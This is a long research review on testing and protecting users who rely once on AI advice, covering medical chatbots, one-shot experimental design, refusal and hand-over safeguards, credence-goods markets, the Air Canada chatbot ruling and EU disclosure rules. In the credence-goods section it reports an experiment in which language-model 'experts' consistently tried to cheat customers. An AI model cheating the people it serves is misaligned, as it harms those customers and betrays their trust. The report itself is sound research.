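*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four conversations that began with vague, misspelt messages. In one, the patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The patient only later mentioned a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing, which together suggest ketoacidosis.

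In nine of the 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies were to a patient who wrote "chest hurt", and all began with emergency warnings and questions. None of the three replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illnesses or medication. Once a patient revealed the decisive facts, the models recognised the danger and advised urgent care, so they had the necessary medical knowledge but hadn't asked for the facts they needed to apply it.

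A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the nine early pieces of advice to zero. In ten of the 12 conversations, it also led the models to write a summary that the patient could read to a doctor, up from none. But the instruction didn't make them ask the right question. In another set of runs, where a simulated patient disclosed facts only when asked, the diabetes came up before a scripted hint in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. The models did always find out about the long car journey that pointed to a blood clot in another patient's leg. The test is tiny, with one run per model and condition, so it can show that these failures occur but not how often.

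The much larger *CARE-Bench* presents symptoms in stages and scores whether a model's reply fits what the patient has disclosed so far. It tested 11 models on 269 such stages. When told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the replies where that was the right step. More often, they recommended care too early.

That figure may make the chatbots look somewhat worse than they are. A request for brief, action-oriented replies could discourage questions. Each reply also got only one label, so a reply that asked a question but mainly told the patient to see a doctor may not have counted as asking. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and scored the replies, although people reviewed the difficult cases. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

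### Why an honest warning may not be enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are vomiting and suspect food poisoning. Ten of them take insulin, and two of those ten are developing ketoacidosis. Among the other 990, one has a different emergency. Based only on these messages, a chatbot could accurately tell each person that the chance of an emergency is 3 in 1,000, but the two people with ketoacidosis would then probably stay in bed.

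Suppose the chatbot asks each person whether they take insulin. The chance of an emergency is 2 in 10 (20%) for those who say yes and 1 in 990 (0.1%) for the rest. The answer works like the case-specific cues in the previous section. Those who say yes include two of the three emergencies and only eight of the 997 other people, a far better ratio than a confidence score is likely to achieve.

The earlier sections treated an AI's limits mostly as something a developer could measure and describe to the user. Here, part of the limit comes from what the user leaves out, and the user can't correct for that without knowing which facts matter. A warning that the chatbot may be wrong gives the vomiting patient no reason to mention insulin. Lin argues from the Oxford and Mount Sinai results, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, that chatbots need to get better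 at asking for information that patients may not realise is relevant. Doctors have long relied on such questions. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

A question helps only if the person sees it. When Hua and colleagues sent the vomiting message to ChatGPT itself in July 2026, the reply included a question about major medical conditions, but only near the end, after a list of symptoms, advice on fluids and food, and seven reasons to seek urgent care. Someone who feels sick may stop reading before reaching it. Putting the question first makes it harder to miss but delays the advice, and some people will close the chat without answering. To help them too, a first reply could include what to do if the answer is yes: "Do you have diabetes or take insulin? If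 so, don't wait for my answer. Get medical help now." None of these studies tested such a reply on people.

The system also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. Given only a patient's basic details, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model could tell emergencies from non-emergencies for about half of users, at a 5% error margin. It would need more information for the rest. That margin may be too generous when the error is a missed emergency, and a stricter one would mean asking more people further questions.

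## How can understanding be tested when each user has one try?

A chatbot that asks about insulin before it says anything else might save a life, but to find out, researchers would have to test it on people who see the question only once. Most experiments on how people use AI instead give each participant many tries and show the right answer after each one.

### What thirty rounds measure

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. In each round, people either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer. They then saw the right answer next to the AI's and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

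The researchers compared these estimates with what a perfect learner would believe. Let p₀ be the belief a person starts with, and S the number of past answers that this belief is worth to them. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the perfect learner believes that the AI's chance of being right is

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

Someone who starts at 80% and gives that belief the weight of ten answers should drop to 55% after seeing three right and seven wrong answers on grammar. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula requires.

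For someone with one try, c and f are both zero, so the formula gives p₀. How fast people learn from an AI's results doesn't matter in that case. Of the 7,200 decisions in the experiment, only 240 (each person's first) came before any feedback.

Biswas and colleagues chose immediate feedback because it gives clean evidence about learning, but they say it isn't meant to mimic every use of AI. It suits a programmer, who can see right away whether the code runs. They call their design "one-shot", but they mean only that people accepted or rejected each answer without a follow-up conversation.

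Their results on where p₀, the starting belief, comes from are more useful here. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about eight percentage points higher. People who finished one task ten points more confident in the AI also started the next, unrelated task three to four points more confident, so some confidence evidently carries over to a new subject.

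Averaging over many rounds can also hide how people do on their first try. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. The share of good moves dropped from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds, then recovered to 33% over the last five. People partly adapted, which someone with only one try can't do.

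### One failure per person

The alternative is to give each participant a single critical case and record what they do. Suppose researchers want to test a warning on a mushroom app. They randomly assign people to see no warning, a general disclaimer or a sentence about the specific mistake the app makes. Each person then gets one answer, written in advance by the researchers, and decides whether to accept it, reject it or pay a little for an expert's opinion. Participants don't learn whether the answer was correct until the experiment is over.

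The test needs a group that gets no warning, and the Volvo experiments had no comparable group. If the warning is meant for long-time users, participants also need to see a run of good answers first, because a warning seems to have less effect after safe experience.

Researchers have used parts of this design. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) had each participant plan courses with an advisor only once, so that earlier rounds couldn't influence their judgement, but then asked them to rate the advisor and the AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to an AI and decided again. Between 38% and 44% of them switched from approval to rejection. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots also came close, giving each person at most two scenarios and no feedback.

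A single failure also arouses less suspicion than a series. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had an advisor that was wrong four times, and they saw the right answers. They thought it about as likely that someone had told the advisor to mislead them (5.9 out of 7) as that it had made honest mistakes (5.7). Their suspicion was correct, but participants who suspect a set-up may stop behaving like ordinary users.

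### Why not just ask people?

A quiz or a questionnaire is much cheaper than a staged failure, but a quiz on an AI's limits only tests whether people remember them. As the Volvo drivers showed, people also have to recognise when a limit applies and act in time.

Training can improve people's self-assessment without improving their answers, so a researcher who measures only self-assessment may wrongly conclude that the training worked. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial on logic puzzles made people better at judging their own performance. Among those who had misjudged it, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 puzzles. Yet on puzzles where the AI gave wrong advice, the tutorial changed the share of correct final answers by an estimated −1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from −9 to +6.

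Ratings of trust have a similar problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and notes that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI invents things and is weak at maths, but still relied on it heavily.

Trust ratings have some predictive value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-question trust scale predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who thought the AI competent were somewhat more likely to follow it, though no other kind of trust predicted their decision. Evidence is mixed on whether a general tendency to trust predicts reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which it didn't, whereas Biswas and colleagues found that it did.

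Answers to even a careful question about beliefs can be hard to interpret. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of the estimates hadn't moved after feedback. Those that did move changed by nearly as much as the formula required. A person whose estimate stays at 70 may have learned nothing, or may have shifted to 72 and not bothered to move the slider. Ratings can help explain why a warning worked, but researchers should judge whether it worked by what people did.

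### Right answers belong in the test

If every participant gets a wrong answer, a message that makes people reject everything will score best. Half the participants, chosen at random, should therefore get a right answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

In an experiment on judging art, Liu found that participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The link was weaker in a dermatology experiment, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

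Suppose a warning lowers the share of people who follow a wrong answer by a, and the share who follow a right one by b. If the AI is wrong with probability p, following a wrong answer costs W and rejecting a right one costs G, the warning does more good than harm when

p × a × W > (1 − p) × b × G.

If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a warning lowers both shares by 14 percentage points, W must be more than 49 times G for the warning to do more good than harm. That is easily true when W is the harm from eating a death cap and G is the value of a lost dinner, but it is probably false for a film recommendation.

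Researchers also need to know how people would have done on the same cases without the AI. In a trip-planning experiment, people seemed to cope worse with wrong advice when the task was more complex. Most of that pattern disappeared once Liu accounted for the answers people gave before seeing the advice, because they had already been doing worse on the complex tasks.

### Losses that no user could avoid

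A fair test shouldn't count a wrong answer against the user or the warning if the user made sensible use of all the available information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the best choice between the AI's answer and the person's own. Nobody with that information and those two choices could have avoided the losses that the ideal decision-maker still has.

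They divide the remaining loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. If R is the ideal decision-maker's average score, B the real users' score, and Rᵐ the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real users do, then

reliance loss = R − Rᵐ

discrimination loss = Rᵐ − B.

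(The researchers also divide both by the amount that the ideal decision-maker gains over simply always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better.)

In an invented example, a hundred people each disagree with an AI once, on a question with two possible answers. In 60 of the cases the object looks ordinary, and the AI is right in 90% of them. In the other 40 it looks odd, and the AI is right in only 30%. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the ordinary cases and the person on the odd ones, making 6 errors on the ordinary cases and 12 on the odd ones, or 18 in total.

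The real users follow the AI 80 times, on 50 ordinary cases and 30 odd ones, and make 38 errors. Someone who followed it 80 times but chose the best cases to follow it on would make 26. So 18 of the 38 errors are unavoidable, 8 come from following the AI too often, and 12 come from following it on the wrong cases.

If a disclaimer cut the number of followers to the ideal 60, but those 60 were spread at random over the ordinary and odd cases, users would make about 47 errors, more than before. To do better, they need help telling the two types of case apart.

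The method works with any payoffs, so it can handle errors of unequal cost. If following a wrong answer costs W and rejecting a right one costs G, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI only when its chance of being wrong is below

G / (W + G).

With W = 19 and G = 1, the limit is 5%. Even in ordinary cases, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, so the ideal decision-maker now rejects all its answers. The users behave exactly as before, but their losses are very different.

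| Source of the loss | Both errors cost 1 | Following a wrong answer costs 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 18 | 66 |
| Following the AI too often | 8 | 320 |
| Following it on the wrong cases | 12 | 120 |
| Total | 38 | 506 |

Users most need help telling cases apart when the errors are equally harmful. If one error is far worse, a blanket rule against using the AI removes most of the loss. How much loss is unavoidable also depends on what people are able to do. If a reliable check added a loss of 0.5 per case, checking all 100 cases would add 50, which is less than the 66 that the ideal decision-maker loses without that option.

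Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, on law-school admission questions, people followed the AI too often but lost little by it. Most of their avoidable loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have done barely better than someone who copied it. An experiment like that is a poor test of whether people know when to doubt an AI.

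The method needs each person's own answer, and asking for it first can change what they do next. In the third experiment, on predicting re-arrests, people who made a prediction before they saw the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. For a test of one-shot decisions, it may be better for a separate group to answer the same cases without the AI. The losses can then be estimated only for whole groups, since one decision doesn't show how often a person follows an AI.

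### How many people it takes

One decision per person means that a test needs many people. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. To compare two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, they need roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of a false alarm. The table shows what it takes to detect a warning that halves the failure rate.

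| Failure rate without the warning | With the warning | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 14% | 130 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

For low rates, n is close to 47 divided by the starting rate, so testing for a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many people. These figures cover only wrong answers, and testing the effect on right answers too roughly doubles the total.

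The first row starts at 28%, the share of Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle. The groups in that comparison had only 15 or 16 drivers each, so they had almost no chance of showing which instructions worked better. Even if four of 15 drivers had crashed in one group and none in the other, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10).

Larger studies have the same difficulty detecting smaller effects. Jones and colleagues had between 39 and 61 people in each group of their third experiment. That was more than enough to detect the effect of an advisor's record on people who received feedback, because a gap as wide as 67% against 21% needs only about 15 people per group. But without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A good record could have made the advisor anywhere from 10 points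 more persuasive to 30 points less.

Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. If a warning cuts failures from 28% to 14%, a study with two groups of 50 will find a significant difference about 40% of the time, and only when the observed gap is at least 16 points or so. If journals publish mostly significant results, readers will see an inflated effect. A finding of "no significant difference" in groups of this size is also weak evidence that a warning doesn't work.

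Giving each person more rounds is a poor substitute for testing more people, because participants who have found out about one failure are no longer first-time users. Asking each person for several decisions without feedback would help a little. But someone who accepts one wrong answer is probably more likely to accept the next, so researchers learn less from ten decisions by one person than from one decision by each of ten people.

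Staging the failure keeps the number of users manageable. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and researchers wait for errors to occur naturally, they need 13,000 users in each group to observe 130 wrong answers.

### The wrong number to pass on

Testing the AI itself is easier, because it can answer the same question many times. But the usual result, its average accuracy, isn't very useful to someone who will ask only once.

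*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly, repeatedly, their average fell to 86%.

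Neither 97% accuracy nor 86% consistency measures the risk that a particular user faces. Suppose a model is wrong 3% of the time and all its errors fall in the 14% of question families where it is inconsistent. The error rate in those families is then 3/14, or about 21%, and in the others it is close to zero. A user whose question belongs to an inconsistent family can't learn of this higher risk from the 97% figure. The 86% figure would mislead them too, because they need only one right answer, not a whole series.

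Average scores suit people who ask hundreds of different questions and can accept a few mistakes, since their good and bad luck will roughly cancel out. For a single question, the average is a reasonable estimate only if nobody knows anything about how the AI does on that type of question and the test had the same mix of questions that people ask. Tests often have a different mix, which is why Vafa and colleagues measured performance on the questions people choose to ask.

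Developers often know something about the type of error a model makes. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and more time to reason helped the models much less with these than with text. Someone who has just uploaded a photo would learn more from "this model sometimes misreads details in pictures, even easy ones" than from any overall percentage, and more still from a percentage for that type of picture.

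The researchers designed the benchmark to expose errors and kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly, so its percentages don't measure how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. They show that a model can be nearly perfect on average and still unreliable on tasks that few people would think to double-check.

### Failures that nobody should stage

Realistic tests are most dangerous for the decisions where a good warning matters most. For example, no ethics committee would let researchers tell a forager that a death cap mushroom is safe to eat. Researchers therefore have to give up some realism.

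One way is to have people make a real decision while keeping the harm small. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and gave participants the correct answer to every question they had seen. People who agree in advance to be deceived may be more on guard than usual, though these participants still followed a lot of bad advice.

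Researchers can also simulate a dangerous choice without its consequences. Participants could sort real or model mushrooms into "eat" and "leave" baskets, and an expert would then take both away. But people who know that nobody will get hurt may be careless, as some of the Volvo drivers admitted. Researchers can partly check for this by paying some participants much more for a safe choice and comparing the groups. If a warning works equally well at both levels of pay, it is somewhat more likely to work when the stakes are even higher.

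Researchers can also introduce a harmless error on purpose, such as having an app call an edible mushroom poisonous. A user who believes it only misses a meal. The test shows whether people check the app's answers at all, but not whether they would check an answer they were hoping to hear.

Researchers can answer some questions without exposing more people to wrong advice. Liu used public data from five experiments in which a total of 1,074 participants had already received wrong advice. But the original researchers chose the messages and tasks, and most of their participants made many decisions rather than just one. Researchers can also have a language model play a patient, as Hua and colleagues did, to test whether a chatbot asks about diabetes, but this can't show whether a sick person would read the question.

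Usage logs can supply large samples. A developer could randomly assign users to see one of two versions of a warning during ordinary use and count how many in each group open the link to a poison centre or answer the chatbot's question. Experts could then review a sample of the answers to find which were wrong. Random assignment matters because people who happen to see a warning may differ in many other ways from those who don't.

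Logs rarely show what happened next. A user who closes the app after a warning may have thrown the mushroom away or cooked it. To find out, the developer would have to contact people afterwards, with their permission, and some of those who were harmed might not reply. An expert who reviews the logs and finds that the app approved a death cap an hour ago also has a duty to try to warn the person who asked, because there may still be time.

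## What can protect the user when telling is not enough?

Safety engineers first try to design a hazard out of a product, then guard people against what remains, and warn only about hazards they can neither remove nor guard against. A paper shredder, for example, has a slot too narrow for most fingers, a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts the lid, and a sticker about loose ties. The narrow slot protects people even if they never read the sticker, which works only if they read it, remember it and notice that their tie is hanging over the slot.

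According to the engineering association VDE, the standard EN 18228 sets the same order for AI systems: safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE says the EU's AI Act doesn't rank these measures, but the Act's wording comes close to a ranking. The European Commission's *Article 9* calls first for design that eliminates or reduces risks as far as technically feasible, then for controls on "risks that cannot be eliminated", and last for information and training.

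For AI advice, designing the hazard out mostly means giving fewer wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues mention retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a trusted collection and bases its answer on them. Guards are meant to stop the wrong answers that remain from doing harm. A system can decline to answer, pass the question to a person, ask for a second source, or delay an action until someone has a chance to object.

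### Declining to answer

A refusal helps only if people do better without the answer. Suppose that when an app calls a mushroom edible, it is wrong 2% of the time. People who get no answer either do something safe, such as asking an expert or leaving the mushroom alone, or trust their own judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time. If a share s of them do something safe, their risk is

(1 − s) × 10%.

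That is below 2% only if s is above 80%, so the refusal makes foragers safer on average only if more than 80% of them respond sensibly. The man in Nara already thought his mushrooms were edible. A refusal might have stopped him, or he might have cooked them anyway.

Refusing to answer is safest when the user can safely do nothing. If an AI system won't identify a mushroom, the user can leave it uneaten. But someone with a sudden, terrible headache who gets no answer may go back to bed, which is dangerous. The system can reduce this risk by including the safe option in its refusal: "I can't judge this headache. Because it came on suddenly, get emergency care now."

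A system could also decline to answer only when it has reason to doubt its answer. The flag in the section on warnings marked 160 wrong answers and 980 right ones. If the system withheld all the flagged answers, users would lose about six right answers for every wrong one they avoided. That is worthwhile when a wrong answer can kill, but users would still receive 40 wrong answers that the flag missed.

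Some evidence suggests that people respond when a system says it has no data to answer from. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Kaate and co-authors on an AI-generated persona that made up a response to an unanswerable question. They list explicit statements that no data exist among the cues that change behaviour, but doubt that a company's chatbot would make such statements unprompted.

### Passing the question on

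Handing a question to a person can get the user a better answer, but someone has to be available. Suppose a chatbot gets a million questions a day and hands over the 11.4% that the same flag would mark. At five minutes each, answering them takes 9,500 hours a day, or about 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts. If only one in a hundred of the flagged questions is serious enough to hand over, 12 people are enough. Sending users to an outside service is cheaper for the developer, but the service then bears the cost, as the French poison centres found.

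The reviewer also has to think independently. Many of the Berlin engineering students ordered the repair that a faulty aid recommended, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may similarly approve it even if it is wrong. Looking at the photo first would take longer but make the check more useful.

Checking a second source is easier. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and another source is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the other source also makes half of the AI's errors, both are wrong at least 1% of the time. Two apps trained on the same mislabelled photographs would therefore be a poor check on each other, as would two answers from the same chatbot.

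Links to sources help only people who open them, so a system could quote the relevant passage next to its answer, where readers can see a contradiction without clicking. An explanation is no substitute for a source. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

### Actions that a user can undo

An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or booking flights, can make a mistake before the user has read anything. Its developer can often make the action reversible. The agent can move files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or choose a booking with free cancellation.

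If p is the chance of a wrong action, L the loss it causes, and u the share of errors that the user notices in time, a chance to undo the action saves on average

p × u × L.

If p is 2%, u is 50% and L is $500, that comes to $5 per action. A refundable ticket is then worth buying if it costs $3 more, but not if it costs $40 more.

Reversible actions give people a second try only if they notice the error while they can still undo it. A customer can see from the confirmation that a hotel is in the wrong city, but may not discover that an insurance policy excludes floods until their house has flooded. Delaying an urgent action also does harm.

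Asking for approval before every action wears people out. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day and 1% of its requests are mistakes. A user who reads each request for ten seconds will spend more than eight minutes a day to catch one mistake every two days. After a long run of harmless requests, many people will probably approve the next without reading it, much as people in the gambling experiments discounted a warning that came after a safe run. If only two of the 50 actions are irreversible, the agent can ask about those two and let the user undo the rest. It should also state the consequence when it asks, for instance that the money will go to a new recipient and that the bank can't recall it.

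### What a developer can learn from everyone's single try

A developer may see 100,000 decisions in a season, even though each user makes only one. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes only 3,000 checked cases, but the developer doesn't know how the decisions turned out.

Asking users how things went can give very misleading results. Suppose 10,000 people eat a mushroom that an app called edible, and 20 of them are poisoned. If half of the poisoned people report back but only 2% of the others do, the developer gets 10 reports of poisoning and about 200 reports of no harm. The error rate then looks like 4.8% when it is really 0.2%. It could also look like zero if the people who got sick blamed undercooking. And people who threw the mushroom away, like the woman in Hong Kong with her crab, have no outcome to report.

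A better method is to have experts check a random sample of cases, whatever the users did. The next user could then see an error rate for cases like theirs, but narrow groups need a lot of checking. If 3,000 checked cases are spread evenly over 50 types of mushroom, each type has 60. Even with no errors among those 60, the true error rate for that type could be as high as 5%. The developer could use half of the checks on the most dangerous type, which would lower its upper limit to 0.2% if the experts found no errors. If they did find some, the next user could read: "Experts checked 1,500 of our answers about white mushrooms. In 30 of them, we called a poisonous mushroom edible. Don't eat this one unless an expert has seen it."

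An experiment on choosing between AI systems gives some support for publishing such figures. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose from ten AI systems, some of them poor, for tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But when people also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, they handed over only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than if they had handed over everything. So people can use good figures to avoid a bad system and still underuse a good one. Participants also chose repeatedly, over ten rounds, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a first choice.

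Privacy limits what a developer can collect. A record of outcomes may contain symptoms, photographs and locations, and the narrower the group, the easier it is to recognise a person in it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary, and they must delete the data once the bias is corrected. To keep a general record of what happened to users, a developer would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

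Medical devices already have a partial record of failures. In the United States, adverse-event reporting applies to all devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). These reports can reveal a new type of failure, but only if somebody connects the harm to the device, and they don't give an error rate without the number of uses.

### Why reputation is a poor guide to advice

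If users could recognise bad advice, developers whose systems gave it would lose customers. Economists have studied what happens when buyers can't judge what they are sold. People can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term credence goods for purchases where buyers can't tell even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Car repairs are the standard example. The car runs again, but the owner doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still have this worry after paying the bill.

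Much AI advice is a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Suppose that 30 of every 10,000 people who ask a chatbot about symptoms have an emergency. One chatbot misses 3 of these emergencies (10%) and another misses 15 (50%). Even if everyone whose emergency was missed leaves a bad review, the chatbots' ratings will differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the worse chatbot also sends fewer healthy people to hospital, it may get the better rating.

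Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers knew whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive service, and customers didn't. The researchers varied four conditions:

- whether sellers had to provide a service good enough to solve the problem (liability)
- whether customers could see which service they had received (verifiability)
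- whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation)
- whether customers could choose between sellers (competition).

Liability made a large difference and verifiability little or none, although in theory either should have been enough to make the market work well. Reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices, but without liability, sellers still often provided too little.

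Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a similar market in which each customer had only one try and some of the experts were language models. The numbers show why liability matters. Half of the customers have a big problem and half a small one. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A selfish expert without liability always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two prices, P. The customer can then expect

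0.5 × 10 − P = 5 − P.

Customers get 1.6 if they stay away, so the highest whole-number price they will accept is 3. At that price, they make 2 on average and the expert makes 1, but big problems go unsolved. If liability requires experts to solve every problem, their average cost rises to 4, but every customer gets 10. At a price of 5, the customer makes 5 and the expert still makes 1. Liability doubles the total gain from 3 to 6, even though the customer has learned nothing about treatments.

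When language models acted as both experts and customers without liability, no deals succeeded. The model experts consistently tried to cheat, though instructing them to care about others reduced this. Unless liability protected them, human customers generally avoided model experts more than human ones. Disclosure also helped when human experts could choose a model's goals and customers could see that choice. Experts whose models cared about others won customers from those whose models were selfish, and the market worked very well even without liability.

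These experiments are about cheating, whereas a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom gains nothing from the error. The closer parallel is a developer who saves money on testing because customers won't notice the difference. Liability was also perfect in the laboratory, because the rules made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, whereas a real customer has to discover the harm, prove it and sue. Reputation does sometimes help customers. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer and co-authors in which online ratings improved their outcomes, though letting them diagnose the problem themselves did not.

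### A refund for a bereavement fare

One passenger did discover the harm and prove it, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no such reductions after travel.

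Moffatt also phoned an employee, who put the reduced fare at about C$380 per flight. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying afterwards. Speaking to a person therefore didn't correct the error, presumably because the call was about the size of the discount.

Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

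Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the correct rule was available on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline's third defence relied on its contract terms, which it never supplied.

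Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the ruling actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two slips in addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

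Blanchard and colleagues take *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* as a sign that disclosure gives companies limited protection. Their reading goes a little further than the ruling, which concerned a link to the right answer, not a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. In a mailing-list post, the lawyer Steve Hedley (2024) also called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

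The case was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot, a known price and a clear refusal. Someone who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice and got worse would have to show that going to hospital would have helped, and someone who never learned that the advice was bad wouldn't sue at all. When few people claim, companies have less reason to fix errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs each of 1,000 customers C$650 and correcting it costs the company C$100,000. The correction would prevent C$650,000 in losses, but if only ten customers claim, the company pays C$6,500 and saves money by leaving the error in place. Higher liability would change that, but it could also push developers towards refusing questions they could have answered well.

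### Who has a right to know the limits

Lawmakers can instead require developers to disclose limits before anyone is harmed. The table shows the main European and American rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with an AI, and that content is AI-generated | The person using it, and anyone who checks the content for a mark | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marks on content from older systems) |
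| AI Act, Article 13, for uses such as hiring, education and credit | Accuracy, limits and known causes of error | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for AI in products such as medical devices | The same | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices | Information to support a review of the device | The regulator | Still a draft, and not binding |

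The European Commission's *Article 13* is the most detailed of these. It requires instructions for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, what could make it less accurate, which foreseeable uses could endanger people's health, safety or rights and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Someone with one try needs nearly the same information, plus advice on what to do next.

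But the instructions go to "deployers". SpringLex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* defines that term to exclude anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, so the instructions would reach a hospital but not its patients. A general chatbot that someone asks about a mushroom would probably not count as high-risk. Under the transparency rules that the European Commission summarises, its developer would still have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which most chatbot users know already, and add machine-readable marks that let others detect AI-generated content. Neither duty requires the developer to tell users how often the answers are wrong.

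The National Law Review notes that the duties for hiring, education and credit were due in August 2026, until the July amendment postponed them. The amendment also exempts systems already in use when the new dates arrive, unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may limit Article 13 where other EU law gives equal protection. But the amendment also requires the original developer of an AI system to tell a company that turns it into a high-risk one about known limitations and "failure modes", unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a use.

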